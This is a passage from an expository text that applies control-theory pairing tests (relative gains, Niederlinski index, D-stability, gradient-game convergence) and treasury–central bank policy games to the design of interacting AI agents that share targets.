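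With two agents, the relative gain equals 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the product of the spillovers divided by the product of the intended effects. Mundell's relative-effect rule selects the pairing with κ between −1 and 1, and therefore a relative gain above 0.5. In Kydland's economy, the pairing that converges has a relative gain of 1.4 for the immediate effects and 3.5 after all lags.

Measurement errors matter more when the relative gain is high. If a single measured effect is wrong by a fraction 1/λ, where λ is its relative gain, the true matrix may be singular, and a slightly larger error can reverse which pairing is right. This threshold is 50% for the column but only 3% for the retailer whose approval procedure affected all goods almost equally, where the relative gain is 31. O'Reilly's *M13.4. RGA Analysis*, from a process control textbook, adds that controllers with high relative gains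 need significant retuning before they can perform well together.

For more agents, the designer multiplies each entry of the effect matrix by the corresponding entry of its transposed inverse. This gives a table of relative gains in which every row and column adds up to 1. The table leaves out the timing of effects, though later variants include it, such as the one in *RNGA for non-square multivariable control systems* (2019). The table also leaves out disturbances, as Skogestad (1988) pointed out in *Disturbance Rejection in Distillation Columns*. For example, a change in the feed can upset the products much more under one choice of instruments than under another.

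### The Niederlinski index

The Niederlinski index is the determinant of the effect matrix divided by the product of the intended effects. For the column, it is −123.6/−248.3, or 0.50. With two controllers, the index is the inverse of the relative gain, but with more, it provides information that the relative gains do not.

The index applies to controllers with integral action, which keep moving their instruments until their gaps are closed. Economists assumed this kind of adjustment, at a speed proportional to the gap. According to *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods* (2019), the main conditions are that the plant is stable by itself and that each controller is stable when the others are off. A negative index then rules out the pairing, because no tuning that meets these conditions can make the controllers stable together. A positive index does not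 prove stability when there are more than two controllers.

An invented example with twenty agents shows a problem the index can detect. Each agent's instrument raises its own target by 1 and lowers each of the other nineteen by 0.06. Any two of these agents have a relative gain of 1.004, so checking them in pairs would show almost no interaction. But if all twenty raise their instruments by one unit, each target changes by 1 − 19 × 0.06 = −0.14. Every agent sees its target fall and raises its instrument further, which makes the shortfall worse. The index is −0.42, while the relative gains in the full matrix look harmless at 0.54. Seventeen such agents would still converge, though slowly, and adding an eighteenth would make them diverge, so an organisation that automated one department at a time would get little warning.

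### When one agent stops

Controllers fail, and operators switch them off for maintenance. A controller can also saturate, which means that the device it adjusts has reached a limit, such as a fully open valve, and the controller can no longer respond. Engineers say that a control system has integrity if the remaining controllers stay stable in all these cases. AI agents stop for similar reasons, such as exhausting their budget. An operator may also pause an agent that behaves strangely, but this is a poor safety measure if it destabilises the agents still running.

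The following effects are invented. Agent 1 uses instrument 1 to serve target 1, and so on.

| | Instrument 1 | Instrument 2 | Instrument 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

If all three agents adjust continuously at the same speed, they reach their targets. But suppose agent 3 is switched off and target 1 is too high. Agent 1 lowers its instrument by one unit, which lowers target 2 by two. Agent 2 then raises its instrument by two, which leaves target 1 higher than before. When agent 3 is running, agent 1's cut also raises target 3 by two, so agent 3 lowers its own instrument, which brings target 1 back down. Agents 1 and 2 depend on this correction, even though agent 3 makes it only to meet its own target.

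The Niederlinski index of 1 for the whole group does not reveal the risk, but agent 3's relative gain of −1 does. The textbook published by O'Reilly describes a system paired on a negative relative gain as sensitive to failure. Here, the group diverges even if agent 3 keeps running but adjusts less than 28% as fast as the other two.

The swapped pairing of the distillation column can work in the same fragile way if the steam controller corrects the top in the natural direction and the reflux controller moves in the direction that would worsen the bottom if it acted alone. Ignoring delays, the two are stable together as long as the reflux controller is less than about 2.9 times as fast as the steam controller. But if the steam controller stops, the reflux controller drives the bottom product away from its target.

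Economists had a related idea before Mundell. According to HET Website's *Local Multi-Market Stability*, John Hicks called a system of markets perfectly stable if a higher price for a good reduces excess demand for it whether all, some or none of the other markets adjust. The corresponding test for agents is to calculate the Niederlinski index for every subgroup. *A gallery of diagonal stability conditions with structured matrices (and review papers)* (Sun, 2023) reports a 2012 theorem by Locatelli and Schiavoni that if every subgroup has a positive index, some set of speeds keeps the whole group and all its subgroups stable. If any index is negative, no such speeds exist. The number of subgroups to test rises from seven for three agents to more than a million for twenty.

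Engineers often discard spare instruments so that the number of instruments matches the number of targets. In *Feasible Pairings for Decentralized Integral Controllability of Non-Square Systems*, Tong and Su (2026) criticise this practice for making the system less flexible and reliable. They instead assign a group of instruments to each target and examine every square matrix formed by picking one instrument per group. Groups of three, two and three instruments give 18 such matrices. If every matrix passes a fairly strict stability test, the designer can tune the instruments independently, and the system tolerates the loss of some of them. Tong and Su see a parallel with multi-agent reinforcement learning, where many agents' actions affect a single team reward, but their proof covers only linear systems with slow integral control.

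### Stability at any mix of speeds

A designer who cannot control how fast each agent adjusts needs a pairing that is stable at every combination of speeds, a property called D-stability. With two agents, the sign of one determinant and the signs of the intended effects determine whether a pairing has this property, but Casasanta and Simpson-Porco (2026), in *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control*, describe verification as difficult in general. *Mass action systems* (2024) sets out one necessary condition, which is that no subgroup of agents has a determinant of the wrong sign. A subgroup that did would diverge if all the other agents were slow enough.

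A simpler sufficient condition is diagonal dominance, which requires the intended effect on each target to exceed the sum of all spillovers onto it, ignoring signs. The designer may change the instruments' units before applying the test. The column fails in its original units because 12.8 is less than 18.9. Measuring reflux in units of two pounds doubles its effects to 25.6 and 13.2. Both targets then pass, since 25.6 exceeds 18.9 and 19.4 exceeds 13.2. Sun lists the theorems showing that dominance after such rescaling implies stability at any mix of speeds, provided each agent corrects its own target in the right direction. Every subgroup of agents also satisfies dominance, so integrity follows too.

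For two agents, suitable units exist exactly when the product of the intended effects exceeds the product of the spillovers. Dominance therefore extends Mundell's relative-effect rule to any number of agents, but it is harder to achieve with more of them. If twenty agents all affect one another equally, each spillover must stay below 1/19, or about 5%, of the intended effect. Groups that would converge can also fail the test. If the 6% spillovers in the earlier example raised the other targets instead of lowering them, the twenty agents would fail the test but still be stable under continuous adjustment.

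A small change in the matrix can destroy D-stability. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco discuss a pair of agents in which the first agent's instrument affects its own target only through the second agent's response. The pair is stable at any mix of speeds, but it loses this property if the instrument also directly moves its own target even slightly the wrong way. In their example, with a wrong-way effect of 0.01, the pair diverges once the first agent is more than 200 times as fast as the second. They therefore require D-stability to hold under small errors in the matrix. If it does, agents with integral action can join, leave and change speed independently, as long as they all stay below some maximum speed, which gives the plant time to respond before the instruments have moved far. The proof shows that this maximum exists but gives no usable number for it.

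### Choosing the speeds

When the designer can choose the agents' speeds, much weaker conditions are enough. Suppose three agents form a ring in which each agent's instrument raises that agent's target by 1 and the next agent's target by 3. At equal speeds, they diverge in growing cycles. If each agent adjusts at a fifth of the speed of the one before, they converge, because the faster agents have largely settled by the time a slower one moves. It is better here to assign each agent the target it raises by 3. The relative gains of the pairings then rise from 0.04 to 0.96, and the agents converge at any mix of speeds.

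Fisher and Fuller proved a general result of this kind in 1958. If agents are added one at a time and the group's effect matrix has a nonzero determinant at each stage, some choice of speeds and directions makes the full group stable. Corfmat and Morse showed in 1973 that re-pairing can always produce such a sequence when the full effect matrix is nonsingular. Sun explains that, together, these results mean a stable combination of pairing, directions and speeds exists if and only if the full effect matrix is nonsingular.

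The theorem guarantees stability for the full group but not integrity, because the directions can be chosen freely and an agent may have to move its instrument the "wrong" way for its own target, like the reversed reflux controller. Some agents may also have to move very slowly, and a group that takes years to reach its targets is of little use to a company.

McFadden cited Fisher and Fuller's theorem in the 1969 study of how to assign instruments to economic institutions. To apply the theorem, someone must know the whole effect matrix and work out a suitable pairing and set of speeds. Neck surveys such methods in *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy* and observes that decentralised control theory assumes "the existence of somebody above all controllers" who defines the control laws and supervises the system. A company that deploys its own agents has such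 a person. Neck recommends game theory for a country with an independent central bank, where nobody has that role.

These results mostly assume continuous adjustment, so agents that act at intervals can still overcorrect. *Lags and the Assignment Problem* (Lapan and Enders, 1978) showed that the relative-effect rule cannot guarantee stability in a discrete-time version of Mundell's model. In a large group, spillovers can cause overshoot even if each agent's correction would be exactly right on its own. Suppose each of the twenty agents moves every other agent's target by 6% as much as its own, in the same direction. If they all correct their whole gaps at once, each target moves 2.14 times the intended amount, and the next round of corrections has to be larger. If each agent corrects only 90% of its gap per round, the group converges.

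### Agents that follow their own gradients

Many AI agents learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments that reduce a loss. Suppose an agent's loss is half the squared gap between its target's actual and desired values. The slope of this loss with respect to the agent's instrument is the gap multiplied by the instrument's effect on the target. The agent therefore moves its instrument in proportion to the gap, as Mundell's authorities do, so the pairing tests apply to it too. Two such learners would diverge under the swapped pairing in Kydland's economy, whatever their learning rates.

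Rosen gave a more general condition in 1965, which also covers agents with other losses. Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the slope of agent *i*'s loss with respect to its own instrument when all the instruments are set to *x*. Rosen's condition requires positive weights *w*ᵢ such that, for any two different settings *x* and *x*′,

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)(*F*ᵢ(*x*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*′)) > 0

Roughly, when the agents move their instruments, their slopes must on balance rise in the direction of the move, so that the slopes oppose it. There is then at most one Nash equilibrium, and if one exists, agents that follow their gradients in small steps approach it.

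The practical difficulty is finding the weights. Sharma (2025), in *Small-Gain Nash*, estimates how strongly each agent's slope responds to its own instrument and to each of the others. With two agents, suitable weights exist if the product of the own responses exceeds the product of the cross responses, which is again the relative-effect rule. In Kydland's economy, the own responses are 1.21 for the central bank and 4.51 for the treasury, and the cross responses are 0.21 and 7.89. Equal weights fail because the treasury's cross response is so large. The weights work if the central bank's is between about 3.4 and 406 times the treasury's. They change only how one measures distance from equilibrium and don't affect the agents' behavior.

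Sharma's method also gives a safe step size for agents that learn in rounds. Passing the method's test guarantees convergence, but agents that fail it may still converge.

Real agents estimate their gradients from noisy data. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026) study independent learners in this situation in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*. Earlier work had shown that under a strong version of Rosen's condition with equal weights, the mean squared error after *t* steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*. Chandak and colleagues relax the condition to allow many equilibria and prove a slower guaranteed rate of log(*t*)/*t*^(1/3), with error measured by the size of the remaining slopes. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing this bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps instead of ten times as many, though actual learning may be faster. Under still weaker conditions,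 plain gradient learners can cycle or diverge.

In one example from Chandak and colleagues, two agents' instruments have identical effects, and every pair of settings that sums to zero is an equilibrium. Noisy learners still converge to this set, but the split between the two agents depends on where they started and on chance. The interactions in their examples are symmetric, meaning that each agent's instrument affects the other's slope equally. This symmetry is natural when agents share one objective, but agents with separate targets will rarely have it.

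Convergence alone does not show that each agent has found its best action. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, show that learners can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. One agent's responses can even hold the other at a local maximum of its own loss. For two agents with one instrument each, Chasnov and colleagues find that stable Nash equilibria are robust to changes in learning rates. All of these guarantees apply to agents that set their instruments directly. When agents instead learn the coefficients of a decision rule, as in the linear-quadratic games discussed earlier, the losses have a more complicated shape and the guarantees do not carry over.

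### When the effect matrix is unknown or changes

Measuring an agent's effect while other agents are active gives misleading results. An engineer who tests the reflux while the steam controller is running will eventually see a top effect of 6.4 instead of 12.8. If the relative gain is negative, even the sign will be wrong, so the engineer must hold the other instruments still during each test. Agents that estimate their own effects during normal operation face the same problem.

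The recommended pairing can also depend on the model. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies relative gains to the kiln section of a simulated cement plant. The pairing changed when the researchers replaced the model's single uniform flow of cooling air with three separate flows. Five of the seven new pairs had relative gains between 0.90 and 1.11, but one had 4.91. A designer should repeat the calculation under several plausible models and be wary of any pairing recommended under only one of them.

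Most real systems are also nonlinear, so the effect matrix describes only small changes around one operating point. For example, the methanol content of the top product cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of 12.8 points per pound must shrink as the product becomes purer. If the determinant changes sign between two operating points, a pairing that was stable at the first will diverge at the second. Sharma's test can handle nonlinear losses only within a region where the estimated responses hold. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco leave nonlinear systems to future work.

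If the matrix drifts over time, agents can diverge even if the matrix at each moment would be stable when held constant, because each change may amplify the gaps left by the last. A designer can rule this out by finding one fixed set of weights that satisfies a strong form of Rosen's condition throughout the drift. The distance from equilibrium, measured with those weights, then keeps shrinking, apart from the effect of any movement in the equilibrium itself. The agents must also keep learning fast enough to follow that movement. In the proofs of Chandak and colleagues, the learners take ever smaller steps to average out the noise, so they would eventually be too slow to follow a system that kept changing.

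## Treasury and central bank: coordination failure between two authorities

The pairing tests for controllers assume that each target belongs to one agent, which wants one value for it. This is seldom true of treasuries and central banks, which both care about unemployment and inflation and often want different levels of them. Their adjustments can then converge on a result that both dislike. Nordhaus (1994), in *Policy Games*, studied this problem in the United States, where the president and Congress set the budget and the Federal Reserve sets interest rates.

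### Two authorities that want different levels of demand

In Nordhaus's model, the central bank controls the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. The treasury, which stands for everyone who decides the budget, controls the structural surplus, which is the surplus the government would have at high employment, as a share of national output. A higher interest rate and a larger surplus both reduce demand, which raises unemployment and lowers inflation. But they affect growth differently, because a larger surplus adds to national saving and leaves more for investment.

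Unemployment and inflation move in opposite directions in the short run, so each authority's preferences about them can be expressed as one preferred level of demand. There are then two independent targets, demand and the budget surplus, and two instruments, which satisfies Tinbergen's counting rule. But the authorities disagree about the target values. The central bank wants less demand, because it worries more about inflation, and a larger surplus. The treasury wants more demand, because voters dislike unemployment and inflation arrives later. Apart from their effect on demand, it also likes deficits because they pay for tax cuts and new programmes.

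A small case with invented numbers shows where this leads. Let *u* be unemployment, *S* the surplus as a percentage of output, and *r* the real interest rate in percent:

*u* = 5 + *S* + 0.5*r*

Following Nordhaus, each authority's loss is quadratic:

*L*(treasury) = (*u* − 5)² + (*S* + 1)²
*L*(central bank) = (*u* − 6)² + *S*²

The treasury wants 5% unemployment and a deficit of 1%, while the central bank wants 6% unemployment and a balanced budget. Both combinations require an interest rate of 2%, so neither authority has a reason to want a higher rate.

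### The reaction functions

A reaction function gives an agent's best setting of its own instrument for every setting of the other's. The central bank cannot change the surplus, so it takes the second term of its loss as given and chooses the rate that brings unemployment to 6%:

*r* = 2 − 2*S*

Each extra point of deficit makes it add two points of interest. The treasury has to compromise between its two targets. Its loss is smallest where (*u* − 5) + (*S* + 1) = 0, which gives

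*S* = −0.5 − 0.25*r*

The treasury widens the deficit by a quarter of a point for each point the interest rate rises. On a graph with the interest rate on the horizontal axis and the surplus on the vertical axis, both authorities' response lines slope downwards, and the central bank's is steeper. Each line passes through that authority's ideal point. The lines cross below and to the right of both ideal points, where the deficit is larger and the interest rate higher than either authority wants.

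Suppose the economy starts at the treasury's ideal, with a deficit of 1% and an interest rate of 2%. Unemployment is 5%, which is too low for the central bank, so it raises the rate to 4%. The treasury responds to the higher unemployment by widening the deficit to 1.5%, and the bank then raises the rate to 5%. The next deficit is 1.75% and the next rate 5.5%. Each change is half the size of the last, and the two converge to the Nash equilibrium, a deficit of 2% and a rate of 6%. Unemployment is then 6%, the level the central bank wanted, so the treasury has gained nothing from its extra borrowing.

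A pairing test would not detect a problem here, because the adjustments converge. The damage depends on how much weight the treasury gives its own deficit target. If that weight were halved, the deficit would reach 3% and the interest rate 8%.

Nordhaus was surprised to find that the central bank's views on the budget do not affect its behaviour. In the example, a bank that wanted a 5% surplus would set the same interest rates as one that wanted a balanced budget. Adding a target to an agent's objective may therefore change how the agent scores the outcome without changing what it does. This happens whenever the agent takes the targeted variable as given.

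### Moving first, giving way and compromising

Other arrangements give both authorities a smaller loss than the Nash equilibrium:

| | Interest rate | Deficit | Unemployment | Treasury's loss | Central bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Treasury moves first | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Central bank moves first | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Halfway compromise | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

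A treasury that moves first knows that the central bank will bring unemployment to 6% whatever the budget is, so it has no reason to resist the central bank and picks the deficit it likes. The same happens if the central bank announces a credible rule for demand. Nordhaus recommends such a rule as an imperfect improvement for both sides. In the example, a halfway compromise would still be better for both.

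A central bank that must commit to a rate first knows that a high rate will lead the treasury to borrow more. With these numbers, it chooses 2%, which gives the treasury everything it wants. The bank would even gain by letting the treasury set the rate, since that reduces the bank's loss from 4 to 2. Nordhaus shows that giving in can be the bank's better choice when the two sides disagree mainly about demand and the treasury has little desire for deficits in themselves.

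Stanley Fischer, in a comment printed with Nordhaus's article, objected that the evidence for independent central banks is powerful. Nordhaus's own comparison of industrial countries shows that those with more independent central banks have lower inflation and only a slight tendency towards slower productivity growth. The model predicts both, but Fischer pointed out that it should also predict higher unemployment in those countries, which the data do not clearly show. Nordhaus answers that unemployment returns to its natural rate in the long run, but if so, a single-round game is a doubtful guide to averages over decades.

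The model has a second trap, which can arise even when the two authorities want the same things. If the treasury in the example cuts the deficit from 2% to 1% and the central bank waits to see the results before lowering the rate from 6%, unemployment rises to 7% in the meantime. An elected government may therefore prefer to keep the deficit at 2%.

Nordhaus tested this on Congress's 1993 deficit reduction package, using a commercial model of the American economy. If the Federal Reserve reacted as slowly as it usually had, total output from 1993 to 1999 would be $226 billion lower than without the package, in 1987 dollars. If the Fed offset the package at once, output would be $62 billion higher. Charles Schultze, the other commentator, noted that perfect offsetting would require wild swings in interest rates, and that the economy had done very well since the package passed. Fischer took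 1993 as a sign that sensible central bankers can provide enough coordination without a formal arrangement.

### When two sets of controls are better than one

*Issues in the Coordination of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Blinder, 1982) had already shown the same bad outcome in a simpler game. Each authority chooses between expansion and contraction. The treasury most wants both to expand, and the central bank most wants both to contract. If their policies differ, both prefer low interest rates with a tight budget to high interest rates with a loose one. But whatever the other does, the central bank does better by contracting and the treasury does better by expanding. They therefore end up with high rates and a loose budget, which both rank third of the four outcomes, instead of low rates and a tight budget, which both rank second.

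Moving first does not help in this game, since neither authority would change its choice. In a larger version where each authority can also do nothing, both do better than in the Nash equilibrium, whichever moves first.

Blinder nevertheless doubted that a single authority would be an improvement, and compared the problem to designing a car for student drivers. The teacher's controls would normally override the student's, but that design is less clearly right if nobody knows in advance who will sit in which seat, or if the teacher drives well but has terrible eyesight. Two sets of controls that partly cancel each other may produce a stalemate, which is better than a collision.

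The analogy depends on an argument about why the two authorities' policies diverge. They may have different objectives, believe different theories or make different forecasts. Suppose the treasury thinks that tax cuts do not harm investment and the central bank thinks they do. If one authority controls both instruments and has the wrong theory, it sets both wrongly. Dividing control spreads this risk, because if each authority sets its own instrument by its own theory, one of the two is set on the right theory whoever turns out to be correct.

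Nordhaus describes simulations by Jeffrey Frankel in which policymakers had the same objectives but believed different models of the economy, drawn from a set of eleven. Cooperation improved the outcome in about two-thirds of the cases and made no difference or did harm in the rest.

The gains from a better policy mix may also be modest. Blinder reports two simulations that replaced about 15 years of American policy, starting in the mid-1960s, with tighter budgets and easier money while keeping unemployment roughly the same. The change was so large that in one model the national debt fell by about $45 billion instead of rising by more than $350 billion, but output at the end was only 1.6% higher in that model and 1% higher in the other.

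Unlike a country, a company writes its agents' objectives and can remove any disagreement about them. Disagreements about how the business works, or what will happen next, are harder to remove. Where they remain, Blinder's argument supports keeping control partly divided, provided that the agents' errors are reasonably independent. Two agents that use the same language model and read the same data may well make the same mistake, so dividing control between them would spread little risk.

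### The American policy mix of the early 1980s

Ronald Reagan's administration cut taxes in 1981 while the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was using high interest rates to reduce inflation. By Nordhaus's figures, the high-employment deficit rose to around 3% of national output in 1984–86, and real interest rates were 2 to 4 percentage points higher than in earlier periods. Schultze adds that from May 1983, with unemployment still at 10% and inflation much lower, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than 2.5 points in 15 months.

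Opposed policies do not by themselves indicate failure. Blinder points out that a single, well-informed authority may want to loosen one instrument and tighten the other, just as the retailer needed to order more and approve more strictly. Nordhaus claims that neither side wanted this particular combination. The large deficits, the high real rates and the central bank's control over total demand all match the model's equilibrium.

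Schultze accepted the model as logically sound but rejected it as an explanation. In the model, the treasury borrows more because the central bank has raised interest rates, and Schultze found no evidence that this had happened. The administration chose its 1981 tax and spending policies for other reasons, and the deficits exceeded its optimistic forecasts. Later efforts to reduce them had little success. Blinder, writing in 1982, thought that fear of high interest rates had probably made Congress adopt a less expansive budget that year, the opposite of what the treasury does in the model.

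The deficit and interest rate alone cannot show which of the two explanations is right. Suppose both authorities want 6% unemployment and the treasury wants a deficit of 3%. The result is a deficit of 3% and an interest rate of 8%, the same as in the tug-of-war with a treasury that gives its deficit target half the weight. But here the treasury gets the deficit it wants and would gain nothing from coordination. Only the treasury's response to a rise in interest rates distinguishes the two explanations, and on that point Schultze's account is more convincing.

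The mix may also have been partly deliberate. Blinder notes that Martin Feldstein and others had advocated combining high interest rates, to discourage housebuilding, with tax incentives for industrial investment, and that the administration appeared to have adopted this policy. Fischer offered another explanation, that deficits persist because raising taxes and cutting spending are politically painful, whatever the central bank does. Nordhaus also allows for a treasury that is willing to increase deficits but not to reduce them, so each recession or new programme leaves the deficit and the interest rate higher than before. Schultze considered a similar ratchet for the decades before 1980 and found that it did not fit well, since real interest rates had not drifted upwards and the inflation-adjusted deficit had barely grown.

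A much faster case occurred in Britain in September 2022. On 22 September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate by half a point to 2.25% and confirmed that it would start selling government bonds. The next day, the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, financed by borrowing. Bond prices fell so quickly that pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September, the Bank postponed its sales and began buying long-dated bonds. By 17 October, the government had withdrawn most of the tax cuts. Investors reacted to the combined policy within hours and forced both authorities to change course before they could go through a series of responses to each other.

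### Who gives way when debt grows

In Nordhaus's game, the authorities can stay at a bad equilibrium indefinitely, but government debt may make that impossible. *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Sargent and Wallace, 1981) considers a treasury that sets its deficits without regard to monetary policy. The central bank can refuse to create money to finance them, but then the treasury has to borrow more and pay interest on the new debt. If the real interest rate exceeds the economy's growth rate, and investors will hold only so much debt, the central bank eventually has to create the money anyway.

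In a hypothetical country, debt is 50% of annual output, the real interest rate is 4%, growth is 2%, and the government runs a deficit before interest of 1% of output. To keep the debt ratio steady, the central bank must raise about 2% of output a year by creating money. Half of that covers the deficit, and half covers the part of the interest bill that growth does not. If the bank creates no money at first, the debt ratio reaches 100% after about 20 years. If investors will hold no more than that, the bank must then raise about 3% of output a year. Keeping inflation low at first therefore makes it higher later. People who foresee this may reduce their money holdings immediately, in which case tight money fails to lower inflation even at first.

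Sargent and Wallace framed the argument in terms of money growth, but central banks now set interest rates. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning, 2024) reworks the model with interest rates as the instrument and offers a variant that strengthens the original conclusions. *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (Andolfatto, 2021) also finds that an attempt to lower inflation may backfire when the treasury does not support it. The result depends on the treasury never giving way and on interest rates staying above the economy's growth rate.

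Leeper (1991), in *Equilibria under 'active' and 'passive' monetary and fiscal policies*, turned this contest into a general rule. An active authority sets its instrument without regard to government debt. A passive authority adjusts to whatever the debt and the active authority require. In Leeper's model, the central bank raises the interest rate by α points for each point of inflation, and the treasury raises taxes by γ for each dollar of debt. With a real interest rate of 4%, and leaving out inflation and random shocks, debt follows

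*b*ₜ = (1.04 − γ)*b*ₜ₋₁

The treasury is passive if γ is 0.05, because taxes then rise by more than the interest on new debt and any excess debt shrinks by 1% a year. It is active if γ is 0.03, because the excess then grows by 1% a year. The central bank is active if α is above 1.04, which means it raises interest rates by more than inflation has risen.

An authority is "active" if it ignores the debt, whether or not it moves first. One authority must be active to determine the price level, and the other must be passive to keep the debt from growing without limit. Most countries aim for an active central bank and a passive treasury, so that fiscal shocks do not affect prices. If the treasury is active and the central bank is passive, an unexpected deficit eventually raises inflation.

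Outsiders can find it hard to tell which arrangement a country has. Bai and Leeper (2017) warn that sustainable public finances do not prove that the treasury is supporting the central bank, because inflation can also keep debt stable by reducing its real value. Leeper (2023), in *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions for Central Bankers*, argues that people should call central banks "operationally" independent, since they choose their own interest rates but depend on the treasury for those rates to control inflation.

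The United States has recently had an open dispute of this kind. In July 2025, Congress passed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. President Donald Trump was meanwhile demanding much lower interest rates, partly to reduce the government's interest bill. A central bank that cut rates for that reason would be passive in Leeper's sense. The Federal Reserve held its rate steady until September 2025 and then began to cut it, citing a weaker labour market. The cuts do not show that it gave way to Trump, since a weaker labour market would also justify them. In January 2026, its chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had issued subpoenas over testimony about building renovations. He said the threat of charges was a consequence of setting rates without following the president's preferences.

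A version of Leeper's rule applies to any group of agents that draws on one limited resource, such as the customer-service agents that Ma and colleagues tested. At least one agent has to adjust its spending to the balance of the shared account, and the designer should decide which one before the money runs short.

### What changes when both want the same values

*Symbiosis of Monetary and Fiscal Policies in a Monetary Union* (Dixit and Lambertini, 2003) studies a group of countries that share a central bank but set their own budgets, as in the euro area. Each country's fiscal policy affects the other countries' output and the common inflation rate. Economists had feared that these effects would lead to excessive deficits, which is why European treaties limit deficits to 3% of output. The paper proves that if all the authorities want the same output levels and the same inflation rate, they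 reach those values exactly, even without coordinating. The result holds regardless of who moves first or how differently the authorities weight output against inflation.

The proof is short for a single country. Let *x* be the treasury's stimulus and π₀ the part of inflation that the central bank controls. Output *y* and inflation π are

*y* = *ȳ* + *ax* + *b*(π − πᵉ)
π = π₀ + *cx*

where *ȳ* is the output the economy would produce by itself and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Both authorities want output of *y*\* and zero inflation, and each minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations. Setting the slope of each loss to zero gives one condition for the treasury and one for the central bank:

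*y*\* − *y* = *h*π
π = *k*(*y*\* − *y*)

The weights appear only in the constants *h* and *k*. Substituting the first condition into the second gives π = *kh*π. Unless *kh* = 1, inflation must be zero, and output is then *y*\*. The weights change the slopes of the two reaction functions, but both lines pass through the shared ideal point.

The same argument holds with more countries. Each country has its own output target and fiscal instrument, and all share one inflation target and one monetary policy, so there are as many instruments as targets, which satisfies the counting rule. If the instruments have independent effects, some combination of settings reaches every target. At that combination no authority has any loss, so none has a reason to change its instrument.

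The same happens in the earlier numerical case if both authorities have target values of 5.5% for unemployment and 0.5% for the deficit. The central bank brings unemployment to 5.5%, which leaves the treasury free to choose its preferred deficit, and the interest rate settles at 2%. Any positive weights lead to this outcome. Kydland's two authorities also shared their target values, which helps to explain why they still approached those values after Kydland swapped the weights.

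When the ideal values differ, the weights matter again. Suppose the treasury wants 5% unemployment and a 1% deficit as before, but the central bank wants 5.1% unemployment. With equal weights, the deficit is 1.1% and the interest rate 2.4%, so a small disagreement does little harm. If the treasury gives its deficit target only a tenth as much weight as unemployment, the same disagreement raises the deficit to 2% and the interest rate to 4.2%. In an earlier paper, Dixit and Lambertini found that when ideal values differ, output, inflation or both end up beyond what either authority wants, and that leadership by either one improves the result.

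Agreement on values is also not enough when there are more targets than instruments. If both authorities in the example wanted an interest rate of 1% as well, they would have three targets and two instruments, and their weights would again decide the outcome. The theorem also assumes that every authority observes the shocks and knows how the instruments work, so it does not answer Blinder's concern about conflicting theories. Dixit and Lambertini acknowledge that over a long horizon, with debt to repay, monetary policy may be unable to keep prices stable under every fiscal policy, so shared values for output and inflation do not settle the contest that Wallace and Sargent described.

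### Separate or shared targets

Dixit and Lambertini conclude that there is a case for aligning the authorities' goals instead of limiting deficits, and that such limits may even be counterproductive. A company can follow this advice more easily than a monetary union because it can set its AI agents' goals directly.

Fully separate targets also avoid the conflict. If the treasury in the example cared only about a 1% deficit and the central bank only about 6% unemployment, they would settle at an interest rate of 4%. Nordhaus considered such a treasury implausible, since no elected government ignores unemployment, but a designer can build an agent that does. The harmful arrangement lies between these two, where both agents care about the same target but want different values of it.

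Separate targets require less information, as in Mundell's model, but they depend on a pairing of agents with targets that converges and on every agent being able to do its part. In an example where the shared targets are again 5.5% unemployment and a 0.5% deficit, the central bank's interest rate is stuck at 6%. A treasury responsible only for the deficit would keep it at 0.5% while unemployment rose to 7.5%. A treasury that gave both targets equal weight would let the deficit grow to 1.5% and hold unemployment to 6.5%.

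That protection lasts only as long as the agents' target values match. If someone later lowers the treasury's unemployment target to 5% but forgets to change the central bank's, the two agents will work against each other again. With equal weights, the interest rate will rise from 2% to 3% even though the central bank's instructions have not changed.

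## Two agents that want different values of the same target

The treasury and central bank in Nordhaus's model wanted different unemployment rates, but they stopped adjusting because the treasury also cared about its deficit, which eventually made further borrowing unattractive. An agent without such a second concern has no reason to stop moving the target toward its preferred value, and if neither agent has one, both can keep adjusting indefinitely.

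### One outcome and two efforts

Suppose an outcome *y* is the sum of two agents' efforts, *u*₁ + *u*₂, each of which can be positive or negative. For example, *y* could be the change in one product's stock, with both agents able to place and cancel orders. Agent 1 wants *y* to be 1 and agent 2 wants it to be 0.

If effort is free, agent 1's best response is *u*₁ = 1 − *u*₂, and agent 2's is *u*₂ = −*u*₁. These are parallel lines, so no pair of efforts satisfies both. If the agents take turns, agent 1 sets its effort to 1, agent 2 responds with −1, agent 1 goes to 2, agent 2 goes to −2, and so on. After a hundred turns each, their efforts are 100 and −100, and the outcome still switches between 1 and 0.

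Two sellers' pricing programs escalated in a similar way on Amazon. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one program priced a book about flies at 99.83% of the other's price, while the other charged 127% of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011 before one of the sellers noticed. The parallel is loose because these programs followed fixed formulas and had no target value. Both formulas also hold when the prices are zero, but every round moved the prices further from that point.

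Now suppose that effort has a cost of *c* times effort squared:

*L*₁ = (*y* − 1)² + *cu*₁²
*L*₂ = *y*² + *cu*₂²

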